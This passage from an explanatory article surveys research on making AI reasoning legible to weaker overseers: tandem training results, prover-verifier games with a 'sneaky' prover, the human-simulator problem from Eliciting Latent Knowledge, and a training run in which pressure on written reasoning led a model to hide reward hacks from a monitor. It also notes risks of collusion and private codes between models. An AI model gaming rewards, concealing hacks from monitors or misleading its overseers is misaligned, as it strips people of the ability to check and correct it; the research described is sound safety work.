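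$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\,:\,a_t=\text{senior}} A_t \,\log \pi_{\text{senior}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

where *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position *t*, *a*ₜ is the model that wrote it, and *A*ₜ measures how far the solution's reward was above or below the average. The sum includes only the senior's own tokens. The junior's words affect whether the solution succeeds, but the senior gets no credit for imitating them, which removes the copying problem in the earlier study.

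Both studies switch between models at word boundaries. If the models could switch only at the end of a sentence, training would reward the senior model for keeping control by writing one endless sentence. Switching after every token would break words in half. A model can hardly avoid starting new words, but it can write long formulas that contain none, so Jiao and colleagues flip the coin again after about 32 tokens without a new word.

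They tested the result with longer turns, which are closer to how people would share a task. The senior and junior alternated writing whole steps of reasoning, so the junior wrote about half of them. Handoff robustness is the team's success rate as a percentage of the senior's success rate when working alone.

They compared tandem training with ordinary training and with a version that penalises the senior for departing from the junior's choice of words. The same kind of penalty kept Diplomacy agents close to human play. The success rates below are the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over four problem sets.

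| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Handoff robustness | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped earlier | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Weak penalty | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Strong penalty | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained senior performed about as well alone as the one with ordinary training, with a difference of 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Its performance barely dropped when the junior took over half the work. The strong penalty made the senior nearly as robust, but only by weakening it. A penalty discourages every departure from the junior's habits, including those that improve the solution, whereas tandem training discourages only those that cause the pair to fail.

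Tandem training improved the team's success rate by 2.3 points. Ordinary training had kept 94.3% of the senior's ability, so there was little room for improvement. The gain is probably real, because in a problem-by-problem comparison on three of the four collections, chance would produce a lead this large about one time in a hundred. But when a coin flip decided who wrote each step, tandem training's lead in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 3.1 points to 1.6.

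The experiment also involved only a small gap in ability. The junior was an earlier version of the senior, so the two started with the same vocabulary, knowledge and habits. A person reading a superhuman model's reasoning would not share these. Tandem training could be more valuable with a larger gap, because ordinarily trained models may lose much more performance in a handoff. It could also stop working, because the junior would ruin nearly every solution and leave almost nothing to reinforce.

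### Can the junior predict what comes next?

The table's last column reports what Jiao and colleagues call junior legibility. The junior reads reasoning that the senior wrote alone. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its surprise (cross-entropy) is the average of −log *p* for the tokens the senior wrote. Maia's training minimises the same quantity for human moves.

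Tandem training reduced the junior's surprise from 0.129 to 0.118 compared with full ordinary training, so the typical probability of the senior's next token rose from about 88% to 89%. The effect varied between collections:

| Collection | Ordinary training | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 0.113 | 0.093 |
| AMC | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.139 | 0.126 |
| AIME | 0.147 | 0.147 |

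On AIME, an invitational competition for strong American school students, tandem training did not make the senior's reasoning more predictable to the junior. Yet it improved handoffs more there than on any other problem set, by up to 6.6 points. The set has only 90 problems, so both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a junior can work better with a senior even if the senior's reasoning becomes no more predictable.

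A second measure did improve on AIME. At each position, Jiao and colleagues added up the probability that the two models assigned to the same tokens:

$$\alpha = \sum_v \min\big(p_{\text{senior}}(v),\; p_{\text{junior}}(v)\big)$$

Suppose the senior gives "so" a probability of 60% and "then" 40%, while the junior gives "so" 50%, "then" 30% and "but" 20%. Adding the smaller probability for each word gives an overlap of 50 + 30, or 80%. Tandem training raised the average overlap from 95.7% to 97.2%, with similar gains on all four collections. Overlap takes into account every token the senior might have written, whereas surprise depends on the one it did write.

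The senior with ordinary training added headings, bold labels and dividing lines, while the tandem-trained senior used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives". The junior could predict the tandem-trained senior's text better, and almost all of that advantage came from the openings of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". Steps that made sense by themselves were about equally predictable with either kind of training.

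Stopping ordinary training early also makes a senior more predictable. Ordinary training stopped at the same point, after 120 updates instead of 200, produced a senior that surprised the junior slightly less than the tandem-trained senior did (0.114). But this senior was weaker, and handoffs still reduced its success rate by almost 5%. Jiao and colleagues therefore claim that tandem training gives a better compromise between ability and legibility, which their figures support, not that it produces the most legible reasoning.

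A text can be predictable without being understandable. The junior could easily predict the next line of a long, pointless calculation because it would have written the same line. A step that surprises the junior may also be the one that makes the rest clear to a reader.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

An overseer needs to be able to judge a solution more than to continue it. Kirchner and colleagues trained directly for this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), also using school maths. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct.

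The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, guided by the true answers, and the process repeats. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover might find a style that the verifier accepts whether or not the solution is right. The sneaky prover finds such weaknesses, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to resist them.

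Kirchner and colleagues also tested the solutions on people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Clarity for a small model therefore carried over to people to some extent, and the ability to mislead carried over too. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct.

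Tandem training hasn't had a comparable test with people, but it seems to lose less accuracy and doesn't need a trained verifier. The two methods also reward different things. A solution may be easy to check but hard to continue. For example, a reader may be able to confirm the product of a long multiplication but not fill in a digit missing from the middle of a clever shortcut, because the shortcut is obscure. A junior can also sometimes continue from a false statement as easily as from a true one.

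Jiao and colleagues cite tests by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), which found that models with strong reasoning don't necessarily produce reasoning that weaker models can use. They also cite work on the "collaboration gap" (Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which models that do well alone can do much worse when working with a different model. These findings support training models deliberately for compatibility, but they don't show that tandem training is the best way to do it.

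### From a successful handoff to effective oversight

West and colleagues test legibility as the chess experiments did, by checking whether a weaker partner can carry on. They consider this a demanding standard because the junior has to use the senior's reasoning, not just comment on it afterwards. They also argue that random handoffs stop the senior from relying on tricks, since it can't predict when the junior will take over.

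But the senior takes over again after the junior writes a word or two. If the junior misunderstands a step and writes a wrong number, and the senior corrects it, the team succeeds and training reinforces the correction. The senior could therefore score well by getting better at correcting mistakes, while the junior understands no more than before. Something similar happened in the chess experiments, where the self-play agent's team won even though the agent didn't measurably help its junior.

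Jiao and colleagues accept that a successful handoff may reflect error correction, a division of labour or partly independent reasoning, and doesn't by itself show that the junior understands anything. The measurements of surprise are some evidence that error correction isn't the whole explanation, because they used solutions the senior wrote alone, with no junior errors to correct. But teamwork improved most on AIME, where surprise didn't fall, so error correction may account for more of the gain there.

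Researchers could separate these explanations by handing the solution over once and never giving it back. They could also plant an error in the senior's reasoning and see whether the junior finds it more often after tandem training. The second test is closer to what an overseer does, and neither study includes it.

A junior that understands the senior completely would still be a language model. It can process thousands of words without fatigue, has whatever mathematical knowledge it gained in training, and may handle phrasing that a person finds impenetrable. Even in chess, seniors built to work with a weakened engine failed when paired with a model of human play of the same strength as that engine, and vice versa.

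Jiao and colleagues propose training with many different juniors, and eventually with juniors that match people at particular skill levels. They say the main obstacle is the lack of well-calibrated models of human skill for general language tasks. Chess has Maia, but mathematics, like most school subjects, lacks the step-by-step records needed to build an equivalent. Until somebody collects those records, tandem training can only aim to make a model legible to other models, and any benefit to people will be a side effect.

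### Saying what the overseer will accept

A good model of the overseer would bring a different danger, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI can predict the effects of its actions, so it may know things that the camera doesn't show. Its developers train it to answer questions about the vault, using cases where people can work out the answer.

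Developers hope to get a system that reports what the AI knows, but they could instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the diamond on camera would believe and gives that as its answer. The two systems give the same answer whenever the person would judge correctly, but not if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The honest system would then say that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would say that it is still there.

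Training on human judgements can't favour the honest system, and may favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 30 wrong. A system that always reports the truth matches 970 of their labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000, including the mistakes. More labels from the same people don't help if they contain the same kinds of mistake. Christiano and colleagues considered many other ways to train for honesty, and for each they described a situation in which it could still produce a simulator.

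The problem is especially relevant to models of human skill because they are human simulators by design. If a chess tutor can predict which refutations a 1500-rated player tends to overlook, it can choose explanations that the player will understand. It could also use those predictions to defend a bad move with an argument whose flaw the player won't notice. A system rewarded for the player's approval would have an incentive to mislead the player in this way whenever that was easier than finding a good move.

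Tandem training in mathematics mostly avoids this, because the reward depends on a correct final answer and not on anyone's approval. If the junior builds on a false step, the answer is usually wrong and the senior gains nothing. But oversight matters most for results that no program can check, such as a legal argument or a plan for a new drug. West and colleagues note that tandem training can also use rewards from people or from models that imitate their judgement. Those rewards would have the same weakness as the answers about the diamond, however easily the junior could continue the text.

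They also warn that a model that has learned to write text others can pick up and continue might be better at colluding with other AI systems, or at making bad reasoning persuasive. They suggest requiring ordinary human language, checking results independently and auditing the models, especially if both partners are training and could develop a private code.

### When training makes a model hide its shortcuts

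Google has published an analysis of a small training run in which direct pressure on the model's written reasoning made that reasoning less informative. The run was not part of any released model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
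| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the 100 would have been visible in the model's reasoning at the start, and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown slightly less hacking, even though hidden hacks rose from 11 to 46.

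In a comparable run where training could no longer take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *CoT Monitoring* had already found in 2025 that strong pressure from a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions while still cheating.

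Tandem training puts no such pressure on the reasoning because it rewards only the result. It may encourage the senior to state its intentions, since the junior can't carry out a plan that the senior hasn't written down. But it could also encourage the senior to hide them. Suppose a senior writes that it will pass a coding test by storing the expected answers, and the junior responds by starting an honest solution that fails. The senior would get more reward if it left its plan unwritten and added the stored answers during its own turns. Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Jiao and colleagues, found that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less transparent.

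Neither tandem study could detect this, because both used maths problems in which the only way to earn the reward was to give the right answer. Researchers could test for it by training a pair on tasks with a known loophole and counting how often the senior uses the loophole without mentioning it.
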